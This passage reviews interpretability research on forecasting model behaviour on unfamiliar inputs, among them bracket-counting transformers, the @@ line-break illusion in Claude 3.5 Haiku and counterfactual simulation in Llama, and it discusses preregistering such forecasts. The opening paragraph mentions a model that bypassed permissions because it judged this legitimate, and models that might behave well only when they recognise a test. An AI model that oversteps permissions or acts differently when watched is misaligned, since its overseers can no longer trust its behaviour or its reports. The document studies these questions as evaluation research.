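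Statements about a model's beliefs often imply a forecast. One example, from a system card, is the statement that a model viewed its bypassing of permissions as a legitimate strategy. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions if it had thought bypassing them illegitimate. To test that, researchers would have to change the model's view of the permissions and nothing else, which is difficult. Testing whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test is also difficult, because researchers would have to construct a convincing scenario in which the model could do serious harm. Timing matters too, because researchers often read a model's representations after it has acted, and a representation of a past deception may differ from an intention to deceive.

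The CHIVE results give a rough estimate of how strong the evidence from such a reading is. The autoencoder's descriptions supported the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If a developer gave a cause a 50% probability, a supporting description would raise it to about 61%. A developer who has already read the transcript should raise it much less, because the descriptions mostly repeated what the transcript showed. The ratio might be higher for the behaviours in system cards, but no one has measured it there.

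According to Karvonen and colleagues, most case studies in system cards don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone. Without this baseline, readers can't tell whether a tool's output added anything to what was already visible. A developer could provide the baseline with fairly little effort by asking a person or model that hasn't seen the tool's output to explain the transcript, then publishing that explanation beside the tool's. The comparison would show what the tool had added, though not which explanation was right. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims that rest on tools' readings as no more than suggestive until the tools improve on such a baseline in tests like CHIVE.

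## Forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Two models can give the same outputs on every familiar input and still behave differently on unfamiliar ones. Someone reading a transcript of their familiar behaviour can't tell them apart. In CHIVE, interpretability tools gave no improvement over reading the transcript, but they have a better chance of helping on unfamiliar inputs, because the models may differ internally.

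Researchers call inputs that resemble the training data in-distribution, and inputs that differ from it systematically out-of-distribution. Three studies have examined the internals of models on familiar inputs and used what they found to forecast behaviour on unfamiliar ones. They disagree about whether such a forecast must be based on a faithful explanation.

### Two rules for brackets

For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, researchers trained 270 small models to accept or reject strings of round brackets. The models could learn either of two rules. A counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to close one that opened earlier. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j, the counting rule for a string of n brackets is

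o(n) = c(n)

and the nesting rule adds that o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could classify all of them correctly with either rule. The string)()( separates the two:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) | ( |
| Depth, o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because the depth falls below zero at the third and fifth brackets.

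All 270 models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Some models accepted all 1,000, while others rejected most. Only 28 models rejected at least 90%, so a model described as following the nesting rule usually follows it only approximately.

Another 18 models, all with a single layer, followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings and instead accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. This criterion would have misclassified about a quarter of the familiar strings, so the models can't have been relying on it there, and testing them on additional familiar strings would not have exposed it.

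### Attention heads that track nesting

The models are transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and their layers contain attention heads. At each position in the text, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the ones before it, then collects information from each in proportion to its weight. The models produce their output at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers recorded how each head divided its weight there.

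They call a head hierarchical if it gives every bracket with negative depth more weight than every bracket without it, or the reverse. This must hold on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of bracket.

Most hierarchical heads fell into two types. A violation-detecting head consistently gives more weight to the brackets with negative depth, which in the example are the third and fifth. A sign-matching head does this only if the string ends at a negative depth. If the string ends at zero or above, as the example does, the head gives more weight to the other four brackets. Among models with a hierarchical head, 81% had the sign-matching type, 9% had the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

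The forecast was that a model with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. Single-layer models had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the models that rejected more than half had no hierarchical head, so the forecast missed them.

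These figures need a baseline, and a revised version of the paper supplies one. It forecasts each model's rule from its training settings alone: the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The paper also tests a classifier that uses general attention statistics, such as the largest weight a head gives to any position, and makes no reference to depth. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

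| Information used | Random selection of held-out models | Held-out models with an unseen combination of layers and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models with the same settings were available for comparison, forecasts based only on the settings were more accurate than forecasts based on the heads. When the combination of settings was new, the accuracy of settings-based forecasts fell almost to chance, while the heads remained useful. The heads also helped to distinguish models with the same depth and weight decay, if the rules those models followed differed a lot.

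The classifier based on general statistics did slightly better than the heads in both tests. Attention on familiar strings therefore contains information about the rule a model will follow, but a forecaster can use it without interpreting it as tracking nesting. However, the classifier needs a collection of models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is already known. With the interpretation, a researcher who understands the two rules could guess what a hierarchical head implies without such a collection.

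### Models that form questions

The revised paper repeats the test on 79 larger models, which turn English statements into questions. In the training data, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in every training sentence, but not in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

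The researchers looked for attention heads that gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of their attention just before the model began its question, on at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found such a head in the first three layers of 59 models, and forecast that these models would move the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences too. The forecast was right for 76% of them, and the 59 included 85% of the models that preferred the main auxiliary.

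From these percentages we can work out the approximate numbers:

| | Prefers the main auxiliary | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 |

Forecasting from the heads is right for 57 of the 79 models, or 72%. But 53 models preferred the main auxiliary, so forecasting that preference for every model would have been right 67% of the time. The likelihood ratio for finding the head is (45/53)/(14/26), or about 1.6, which is real evidence but much weaker than the 76% and 85% suggest. A baseline using training settings can't predict which models will differ, because all 79 had the same settings and differed essentially only in their random seeds.

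### Removing the heads

If the heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them, which is called ablation, should make a model follow the rule less closely. In the bracket models, researchers made every head spread its attention evenly over all the positions it could see, which removes any information about depth from the attention weights.

Models with violation-detecting heads then accepted more of the unfamiliar strings, so these heads seem to support the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more of them, so these heads seem to have suppressed the rule. Yet both types of head were more common in models that followed the rule. Ablating one head at a time gave the same results, as did replacing each head's weights with its average pattern.

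A sign-matching head might interfere because every unfamiliar string ends at depth zero, so the head gives more weight to the brackets that don't break the nesting rule and less to those that do. The researchers suggest that such heads either are side effects of learning the rule or malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are leftovers from early training, because weight decay tends to remove leftovers and these heads were more common in models trained with it.

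But this result depends on how the researchers classified the heads. They used each head's behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster would not have. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to make models follow the nesting rule less closely. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings became violation-detecting on unfamiliar ones. The heads used to make the forecasts therefore seem, on the whole, to have helped the models follow the rule. This weakens the bracket models as evidence that a forecast can succeed when its explanation is wrong.

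The question-forming models are a clearer example. Ablating the heads that helped to forecast their behaviour changed the average probability of moving the main auxiliary by less than one percentage point, so these heads had no detectable role in carrying out the rule they helped to forecast.

Ablating the heads on familiar strings was also a poor guide to the effect of ablating them on unfamiliar ones. Ablation lowered the bracket models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on unfamiliar strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, because the effects on familiar strings were so small that they varied little. Still, a researcher who saw almost no change on familiar strings and concluded that the heads didn't matter would have been wrong about many of these models.

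The researchers suspect that the models contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the missing heads on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. The same applies to the question-forming models, where something else may have compensated for the ablated heads.

### Forecasting whether an answer is correct

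Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked mainly with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to forecast which of its answers would be wrong. They used five tasks:

- Deciding whether a price lies between two others.
- Finding the name that occurs only once in a sentence.
- Naming the country a city is in.
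- Answering multiple-choice exam questions.
- Obeying an instruction to feign ignorance of the Harry Potter books when asked where a passage comes from.

The unfamiliar prompts kept the task but changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the currency symbol, the language or the wording.

Their methods start from an account, taken from earlier research, of the steps a model takes to solve the task. For prices, the steps are to check the price against the lower limit, check it against the upper limit, and answer yes if it passes both. The researchers then look for the part of the model's internal activity that holds the result of a step. They run the model on two familiar prompts and copy some of the activity from one run into the other. If they copied the right part, the answer should change exactly as the account implies. A training procedure searches for the part that best meets this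 condition.

Counterfactual simulation uses the same kind of copying to judge a new answer. Suppose the model places Lima in Peru in response to an oddly formatted prompt. The researchers copy the activity that normally holds the country from that run into a run on a familiar prompt about Oslo. If the model now answers Peru, its original answer probably came from its usual mechanism, and the method rates that answer as likely to be correct. Otherwise, the original answer probably came about in some other way, and the method gives it a low rating. The final score averages the results over several familiar prompts.

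The method needs the model's answer first, so it can forecast only whether that answer will match the answer key. It could also miss some errors. If the model had used its usual mechanism but retrieved Chile as the country, copying the activity would produce Chile again, and the wrong answer would get a high rating.

Value probing takes less compute because it doesn't need the extra runs. The researchers train a simple classifier to identify the value of a step, such as the country, from the same part of the activity. If the classifier's confidence in a value is very high on a new prompt, they forecast a correct answer. If the activity lies between two values, or far from all of them, the classifier's confidence should be low, and they forecast an error.

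The baselines were the probability the model gave to its own words and probes trained directly to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Here are the AUROCs for one unfamiliar version of each task, with the best of four ways of measuring the model's confidence:

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe at last word of prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
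| Price, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Name, in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | above 0.99 |
| Country, unusual examples in prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exam question, misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 unfamiliar versions, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than those of earlier methods. Value probing was less consistent. The model's own confidence sometimes predicted its accuracy very well, but became less reliable as the prompts got harder. In one series of tests, Huang and colleagues gave the model two example cities from one country before asking about a city elsewhere. The model was right 89% of the time when the examples came from Vietnam, and its confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With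 examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score to 0.74, while simulation stayed at 0.93.

Simulation differs from the baselines in several ways, so its success doesn't show that using causal features was what helped. A better test is to train the same kind of probe at the last word of the prompt and at the part of the model's activity that holds the step's result (the causal location). These two places are the same in the exam and Harry Potter tasks. In the other three tasks, the probe at the causal location did better in all six unfamiliar versions, by 0.11 on average. For prices and countries, the two probes were equally accurate on familiar prompts, so testing only on those prompts would have missed the causal location's advantage.

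Some activity in earlier layers strongly affected the answer but was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, so a causal role alone did not make a feature useful for predicting correctness. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early steps easily, whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

### An illusion for a language model

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used an explanation to design an input that should make a model fail. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. One of their prompts has lines of at most 50 characters, and its last line stops after 42, at "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and a space would bring the line to 51 characters. The model correctly predicts a line break instead, with a probability of 0.79.

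The model receives text in chunks that don't indicate their length, so it has to work out how many characters each line contains. Gurnee and colleagues found that it keeps a running count in a small part of its internal activity. When they replaced this activity with the average for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line. Removing this activity had a large effect only where a new line was due.

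Certain attention heads help to measure line length by linking each line break to the one before it. The researchers examined these heads in other kinds of text and found that, in lists of changes to computer code, the heads sometimes linked a line break to the characters @@ instead. These characters mark the start of a block of changes, where it can make sense to restart the count. If the explanation was right, putting @@ into ordinary prose should draw the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupt the count, even if the line stayed the same length.

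The researchers inserted @@ into the prompt about aluminium without changing the line's length. The heads attended to @@ as well as to the previous line break, and the insertion substantially disrupted the model's tendency to start a new line.

Any odd characters might have had this effect, so Gurnee and colleagues also tried 180 other pairs in the same positions. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a new line, but it usually remained the most likely prediction. The paper lists seven pairs, including @@, that disrupted the prediction substantially. If those were the only ones, a random pair would have had about a 4% chance of working, which would make the forecast a fairly severe test. But most of the seven look like punctuation from code. Someone who knew nothing about the heads and guessed that code symbols would disrupt the prediction might have done much better than 4%. A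 fairer baseline would compare @@ only with other code symbols.

Two further results support the proposed mechanism more directly. Across the 180 pairs, those that distracted the heads more also tended to disrupt the line break more. The illusion worked, too, when the researchers asked the model to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. If the part after @@ was longer than the other piece, the model correctly chose the other piece as shorter. We would expect this if the model restarts its count at @@, and it would be surprising if the symbols merely disrupted its processing.

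All of this is good evidence for the explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, but it is only one success for the methods that produced that explanation, because it concerns one mechanism in one model.

### Whether the explanation has to be faithful

Realists in the philosophy of science think that a successful theory describes things that exist, such as quarks. Instrumentalists think that a theory only needs to predict what we observe, and that quarks may be just a convenient device for doing so. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* takes the instrumentalist side about explanations of AI models. If hierarchical heads can be used to predict that a model will follow the nesting rule, the explanation succeeds, whether or not the heads carry out the rule.

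The paper compares this approach to genetics, where researchers learn a good deal from correlations, such as the one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. Interventions can mislead too. Editing a cell's genes with CRISPR can activate p53, a gene that suppresses tumours, so researchers may unknowingly select cells in which p53 is defective. Ablating part of a neural network could have side effects just as hard to notice.

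Huang and colleagues take the opposite view that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal how it will behave. Lee and colleagues similarly expect an interpretation that holds up under changed conditions to help uncover the model's real reasoning. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* supports this side by testing simplified stand-ins for models. The stand-ins generally matched the originals less well on unfamiliar inputs. When an original model handled new structures, its stand-in sometimes failed and sometimes did better than the original.

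These results conflict less than the positions based on them, because the studies forecast different things. The bracket study compares many models on the same kind of input. Whatever led a model to learn nesting in training could also have produced heads that track depth. The heads would then indicate that the model had learned the rule, even if it did not use them to apply it. Huang and colleagues compare many answers from the same model, and the changed prompts can break the link between an unused feature and the answer. Similarly, a barometer forecasts storms without causing them, but it would not work in a pressurised aircraft cabin, where its reading no longer depends on the weather outside.

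On this view, an unfaithful explanation should give good forecasts as long as the conditions that link it to the behaviour stay the same. The bracket results fit this fairly well. The hierarchical heads' AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the test models came from an unseen combination of settings. Part of that fall may be due to the single-layer models in the random selection, which are easy to classify because they have no hierarchical heads and never learn nesting. Still, 0.73 is well above chance, so the link partly held after the change.

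The instrumentalist position is also harder to apply to a large language model. The researchers could tell that a head was a reliable sign of a rule only because they could check how a population of models behaved on unfamiliar inputs. Nobody trains hundreds of copies of a leading model for comparison. Gurnee and colleagues had only one model, but they could forecast the effect of @@ because they had an account of how the heads were involved in counting. Knowing the mechanism gives researchers a reason to expect a particular failure even without a record of similar cases.

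Someone choosing between finished models could use a sign of the nesting rule without knowing what causes the behaviour, but anyone who wants to change the behaviour needs to know the cause. Without it, they might damage the wrong ability, as suppressing the neuron in the translation example might. In the bracket models, an engineer who strengthened the sign-matching heads to encourage nesting might well have weakened it.

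### What the researchers knew beforehand

The bracket study grouped models by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, and the paper presents these groups before it introduces the heads. The researchers therefore seem to have known which models followed the nesting rule when they defined a hierarchical head. The definition involves several choices, such as requiring the pattern on 80% of strings and counting a model if it has even one such head, and the paper doesn't describe fixing these choices in advance. Testing on held-out models guards against overfitting the classifiers, but it can't remove any influence that the full set of models, including the held-out ones, had on the definition.

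The question-forming models are better evidence in this respect. The researchers added them after publishing the first version of the paper in July 2025, so the general idea that hierarchical attention forecasts a hierarchical rule came before these models. They still had to define a new kind of head for the new task. When they varied both thresholds in that definition over a wide range, models with the head still followed the hierarchical rule more closely than models without it, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of thresholds.

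Huang and colleagues chose features without using the answers to unfamiliar prompts. They took the steps of each task from earlier research, located them using familiar prompts, and chose their methods' settings on familiar data. But they did use the model's behaviour to choose the unfamiliar prompts, because they wanted changes that noticeably lowered its accuracy. This makes the test demanding, but the results apply to changes already known to lower accuracy. Other researchers had also worked out at least some of the steps in these tasks, which is unusual.

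Gurnee and colleagues came closest to a strict forecast. By their account, they saw the heads attend to @@ in lists of code changes, inferred that the string might disrupt the count in ordinary prose, and only then tried it. They don't report whether they had tried other strings first. If they had, the evidence would be weaker, and only a record made before the experiment could settle the question.

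Lee and colleagues raise a related problem for forecasts based on the geometry of a model's internal representations. A researcher could measure the angle between the directions for two concepts, the number of dimensions the concepts occupy, or the distance between them. Each measure leads to a different forecast about unfamiliar inputs, so the researcher has to choose one before seeing how the model behaves.

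## Forecasts registered before the data are opened

Preregistration lets researchers show that they made a forecast before they saw the result. Before looking at the test data, they write down their hypotheses, their planned analysis and a rule for deciding whether each hypothesis has passed, and deposit the document somewhere that records the date. Researchers running clinical trials have long had to do this. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recounts how psychology adopted the practice during a crisis of confidence in its results. In 2015, a large project repeated published psychology experiments and got statistically significant results in 36% of cases, compared with 97% of the originals.

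AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration when *Reproducibility* (2025) argued that they should. Several interpretability researchers nevertheless registered forecasts in 2026, and many of those forecasts failed.

### How a sealed test works

Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, describes one of the stricter procedures, which has four steps:

1. Commit the hypotheses, decision rules and analysis code to a version-control system, which records every later change.
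2. Train the models and publish a cryptographic hash of each one.
3. Run a frozen script that opens the test set once. The program that loads the data refuses to do so if the registration is missing or someone has altered it.
4. Save the results as they come out and label each one.

A result is confirmatory if Modgil fixed the rule beforehand and applied it once to sealed data. It is exploratory if it came from data that Modgil could examine repeatedly, and post hoc if Modgil chose the analysis after seeing the results it concerns. Once a test set has been opened, it can't be used for another confirmatory analysis, because the researcher could fit that analysis to what the first one revealed. To find out whether one model would have passed without a certain processing step, Modgil used exploration data, although the sealed data could also have shown this.

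A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single parameter in a saved model, or checkpoint, gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If researchers publish a checkpoint's hash before opening the test set and release the checkpoint afterwards, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they didn't substitute a better model.

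A hash doesn't reveal how many other checkpoints the researchers trained and discarded, or whether they had already seen the test data. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) adds that hashes are no substitute for access to the files, since without the files there is nothing to compare with the hashes. Dates also need outside support, such as a public registry's own timestamp, because whoever makes a commit can set its date.

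### Networks trained on fluid flow

Modgil's three studies used small neural networks trained on simulated two-dimensional fluid flow. Researchers can calculate the physical properties of such a flow exactly, including its enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid is rotating. If a network's internal activity tracks one of these properties, people often take that as evidence that the network has learned some physics.

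The first forecast was that a network trained to predict the flow would represent such properties better than an untrained one. For the forecast to be supported, at least three of five properties had to be much easier to read from the trained network's activity, including the Okubo–Weiss fraction, the share of the area in which rotation dominates. The network also had to meet two other criteria, one of them about the fluid's viscosity. On 276 test simulations, three properties improved enough, but the Okubo–Weiss fraction was not among them and the network failed both other criteria, so the forecast was judged "not supported".

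Without the compulsory property, the verdict would have been "partially supported". Modgil had included it so that a network couldn't pass just by detecting how strong the flow was. A researcher who had already seen the results might easily have found a reason to leave it out. Leaving it out would have been a mistake, because a network trained on invented, unphysical dynamics also improved on three properties, and one that saw only single frames improved on four.

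The second study concerned autoencoders, networks that compress a picture of the flow and then reconstruct it. Modgil forecast that their activity would correlate with enstrophy at 0.70 or higher, and two types of autoencoder passed with 0.86 and 0.80. An untrained network scored 0.38. Modgil also forecast that a common training penalty would lower the correlation by at least 0.20 in both types, but this forecast failed because the correlation fell by 0.34 in one and only 0.15 in the other.

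Modgil trained new networks for this test, using new random seeds. The networks from the exploratory stage would have passed on the same sealed data, with a drop of 0.26, compared with 0.15 for the new ones. New test data alone would therefore not have exposed the problem, because the hypothesis came from the behaviour of particular networks.

In the third study, Modgil tested rules for finding "dials" in a specially designed network. A dial is a direction in the network's activity that changes one property of the output without changing the others. One dial was meant to control the overall strength of the flow, and the other its shape (the mix of large and small swirls). The design would pass if both dials worked in at least four of five new networks. The strength dial worked in all five and the shape dial in three, so the verdict was again "partially supported".

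The shape rule had worked in all three of the final exploratory networks. A rule that works 60% of the time would succeed in all three about 22% of the time, so the earlier success was weak evidence. The registered test was also small. A rule with the same 60% success rate would find a working shape dial in four or more of five networks about 34% of the time. Modgil gives a 95% interval of 15% to 95% for the true success rate and recommends testing at least ten networks next time.

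The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis. A probe found a direction that predicted the flow's shape with a correlation of at least 0.97, but moving the network's activity along that direction barely changed the output.

### The path a model rejects

Sion asked whether a language model's activity contains information about an option it is about to reject. Gemma-4-31B read a description of a small maze and chose path A or path B. A probe used the model's activity just before it answered to identify the second stop on the rejected path from six candidates. The mazes came in pairs that differed in the rejected path, and the probe had to be right about both. Random guessing would get both right 1/36 of the time, or about 0.028.

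The registered forecast was that the probe would beat four baselines, with the 95% interval for each difference entirely above zero. With fewer than 180 usable pairs, or fewer than 100 families of related mazes, the result would have counted as insufficient. There were 293 pairs from 200 families, and the probe was right on 0.020 of the pairs:

| Baseline | Baseline's accuracy | Probe's lead, with 95% interval | Passed |
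|---|---|---|---|
| Probe given only the average of the prompt's word representations | 0.000 | +0.020 (0.007 to 0.038) | Yes |
| Probe trained on shuffled answers | 0.020 | 0.000 (−0.021 to 0.020) | No |
| Seven features of the text, plus the model's choice | 0.195 | −0.174 (−0.220 to −0.129) | No |
| Working out the answer by eliminating other stops | 0.020 | +0.001 (−0.016 to 0.020) | No |

The only success was against a baseline that got nothing right. Sion had good reason to expect this, because the probe had scored 0.030 on the development mazes and the text features had scored 0.156. But the protocol didn't allow changes to the probe, so Sion ran the test as planned.

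Sion then investigated the failure on the development data and labelled everything that followed exploratory. The probe could not identify stops on the chosen path even when they were printed in the prompt, so the test had revealed a weakness in the probe and very little about Gemma. Sion's registered protocol had required proof that Gemma could solve the mazes, but not that the probe could read a simple label. Sion would have found the problem before using up the test set if the protocol had included that check.

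A better probe was right on about 69% of development pairs, but Sion noticed that each maze had only two second stops, one on each path. A control that identified the stop on the chosen path and then named the other one scored 82%. Sion redesigned the mazes to prevent this. The new probe identified the first stop on the chosen path 89% of the time, but the first stop on the rejected path 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Sion estimated that a new sealed test would have about a 35% chance of detecting so small an effect, and closed the project without running one. The project therefore neither supported nor refuted the hypothesis that Gemma represents rejected paths.

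### A reversed result

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested whether curvature in the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B is concentrated where the model represents meaning. If someone carries an arrow around a loop on a flat sheet without turning it, it comes back pointing the same way, but on a curved surface it comes back rotated by an amount called the holonomy. Richards measured this rotation per unit area for small loops in the model's activity.

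Richards used a sparse autoencoder to find the active features in each passage. The forecast was that loops in a plane defined by two active features would show at least 25% more rotation (0.223 on a logarithmic scale) than loops in a plane defined by one active and one inactive feature. It would count as corroborated if the whole 95% interval lay above this threshold, falsified if the whole interval lay below, and inconclusive if the interval included it. A fourth verdict, "undefined", was for comparisons that the data could not support.

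Richards took 2,340 measurements, covering three kinds of plane at two sizes for each of 390 passages. Planes with two active features showed about 26% less rotation (a difference of −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149). Under the registered rule, a precisely measured increase of 10% would also have falsified the forecast, so the interval is more informative than the verdict. Another forecast, that rotation would increase steadily from random planes to mixed ones to active ones, was recorded as "undefined" because the random planes were too different in size to compare fairly.

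Richards abandoned the forecast but did not claim instead that meaning reduces curvature. The active pairs were also the most strongly active ones, and the comparison planes already contained one active feature, so either fact could explain the difference. In a later check, a measure of overall distortion around the loops accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap, so the instrument may not have been measuring pure rotation. Richards proposes a new experiment with planes matched on these factors.

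### Revising a hypothesis after it fails

A 2026 forum post reports forecasts about very small transformers. Its author hypothesised that a model keeps in its internal activity only the information it needs to predict the next token. A model trained to continue paths through mazes doesn't need a path's starting cell. The author therefore forecast that a probe for that cell would be at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained model than on an untrained one, but the difference was 0.15.

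The author then weakened the hypothesis by adding that attention copies early inputs forward whether or not the model needs them. This revision could also fail, because the author registered two new forecasts for it, using a model trained on a web server's logs. The first was that the size of the first response in a session would persist in the model's activity, and it did, with a gap of 0.17. The second was that a running count of large responses would be absent, because the model would have to compute it and had no need to. But the count was present, with a gap of 0.22 even after the author controlled for position in the session, so the second forecast failed. Only the claim about copying survived, and the author gives it about a 40% chance of passing the next serious test.

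Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, reports a success. Shan took the difference in Qwen2.5-7B's activity between finding the number before 3 and finding the number after it. Adding this difference while the model was finding the letter after *i* should move its answer from *j* towards *h*. Shan fixed 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operation in advance and tested them on two separate sets of prompts. Five combinations passed on the first set, and a researcher with only that set might have reported five successes. Three passed on the second set, but only one passed on both, with a p-value of about 0.007 after correction for all 36.

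Shan repeated the successful test with different software and got the same numbers. This makes a software error unlikely but adds little other evidence, because the model and layers were the same.

### Methods and claims about models

Most of these forecasts tested a claim about a model, on the assumption that the method worked. Richards didn't test whether sparse autoencoders find meaningful features, and the forum author didn't test whether probes are trustworthy. Shan tested whether one operation carries over between sets of symbols. Modgil's first two studies were about what networks represent and how training affects it. Sion also set out to test a claim about a model, but learned mainly that one probe didn't work.

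Modgil's third study came closer to testing a method, because it measured how often a fixed rule finds a direction that controls the output. But it applied the rule to networks built for the purpose, so the success rate is not evidence about ordinary models.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a failure of attribution patching. This method uses gradients to estimate, without making every replacement, how much replacing each component's activity would change a model's output. Near the end of training, the estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects, so components with higher scores tended to matter less. The paper credits this discovery to numerical thresholds fixed before the analysis, which made failures hard to explain away. But the discovery seems to have come from investigating a missed threshold, not from a registered forecast about attribution patching.

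### Private runs before registration

Experiments on models are often cheap. Modgil's whole programme took about 70 hours on one consumer graphics card, and Sion spent about $4 on cloud computing. Anyone could run a study like these privately, try different settings until it worked, register the successful version and run it again. With the same model and inputs, the registered run would normally reproduce the private result, and the dates and hashes would all be in order.

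Vaccaro shows how much room there is for such a search. She tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to shift towards a number someone has just mentioned. She created 2,430 versions of the experiment by combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some versions showed no anchoring, some showed the reverse, and others showed more than is typical of people. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as evidence that the effect is robust.

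John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. Publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, because others can repeat the final version without learning about the earlier ones.

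In her template for registering experiments with AI agents, researchers therefore report how many prompts they tried in pilot runs, which models they tested, and whether early results influenced the hypotheses. They also give the exact model version and the full text of the prompts, and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. If they want to adjust the design along the way, they register the rule for doing so, such as using harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

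For an interpretability method, the pilots would include the layers, features and kinds of removal that the researchers tried. Suppose they tried ten variants on one set of prompt edits and registered a test of the best one. Its successes count in full if the test uses new edits, but are hardly evidence if it reuses the pilot edits. Readers need the pilot history to tell which happened.

The history also has to be detailed enough to use. Modgil discloses about 70 pilots before the first study, but only in summary, and nobody can reproduce them from the published files. This matters less because that study's forecast failed. A dishonest researcher can leave pilots out, although Vaccaro argues that a public record makes lying riskier.

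*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a study before the model it will test exists, which is a stronger safeguard. No one can run private trials on such a model, and settings tuned to give a desired result on one model often fail on another. The registration needs a rule for which new model will qualify, and the rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Interpretability researchers would also need access to the new model's internals, and might have to train new probes or autoencoders for it. A failure could mean that the new model works differently from earlier ones, so this kind of test suits claims that a method works on models in general.

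Registration doesn't stop people from publishing only their successes. Readers can look for unpublished failures in a public registry, but not in private repositories that researchers open only after a success.

### Vague and safe forecasts

A registered forecast can be so vague that almost any result fits it, and numerical thresholds help prevent this. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) registered six forecasts for each model it tested, each with a numerical threshold for passing, and reported the misses. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) also registered results that would refute its hypotheses, and two of the seven applicable ones occurred. If an instrument or intervention failed its validity check, the forecast was marked unscoreable and could not later be counted as a pass or a failure.

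Authors can grade their own forecasts leniently even when the forecasts are numerical. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives registered ranges for scores on 12 tasks, averaged over six models. Every score was above its range, but the paper counts six forecasts as falsified and six as partially confirmed. One of the forecasts it counts as partially confirmed predicted a score between 0 and 0.05, and the result was 0.112. Since the paper includes the ranges, readers can grade the forecasts themselves.

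A precise threshold can also be wrong. In the redesigned maze study, Sion first planned to count a pair as a success when the probe was right about both mazes, and assumed that guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. But the correct answer switched between the two mazes, so a probe with no information about the correct answers that always gave opposite answers would be right about both mazes in half the pairs. In simulations, such a probe passed the planned test every time. Sion corrected the rule before collecting the data.

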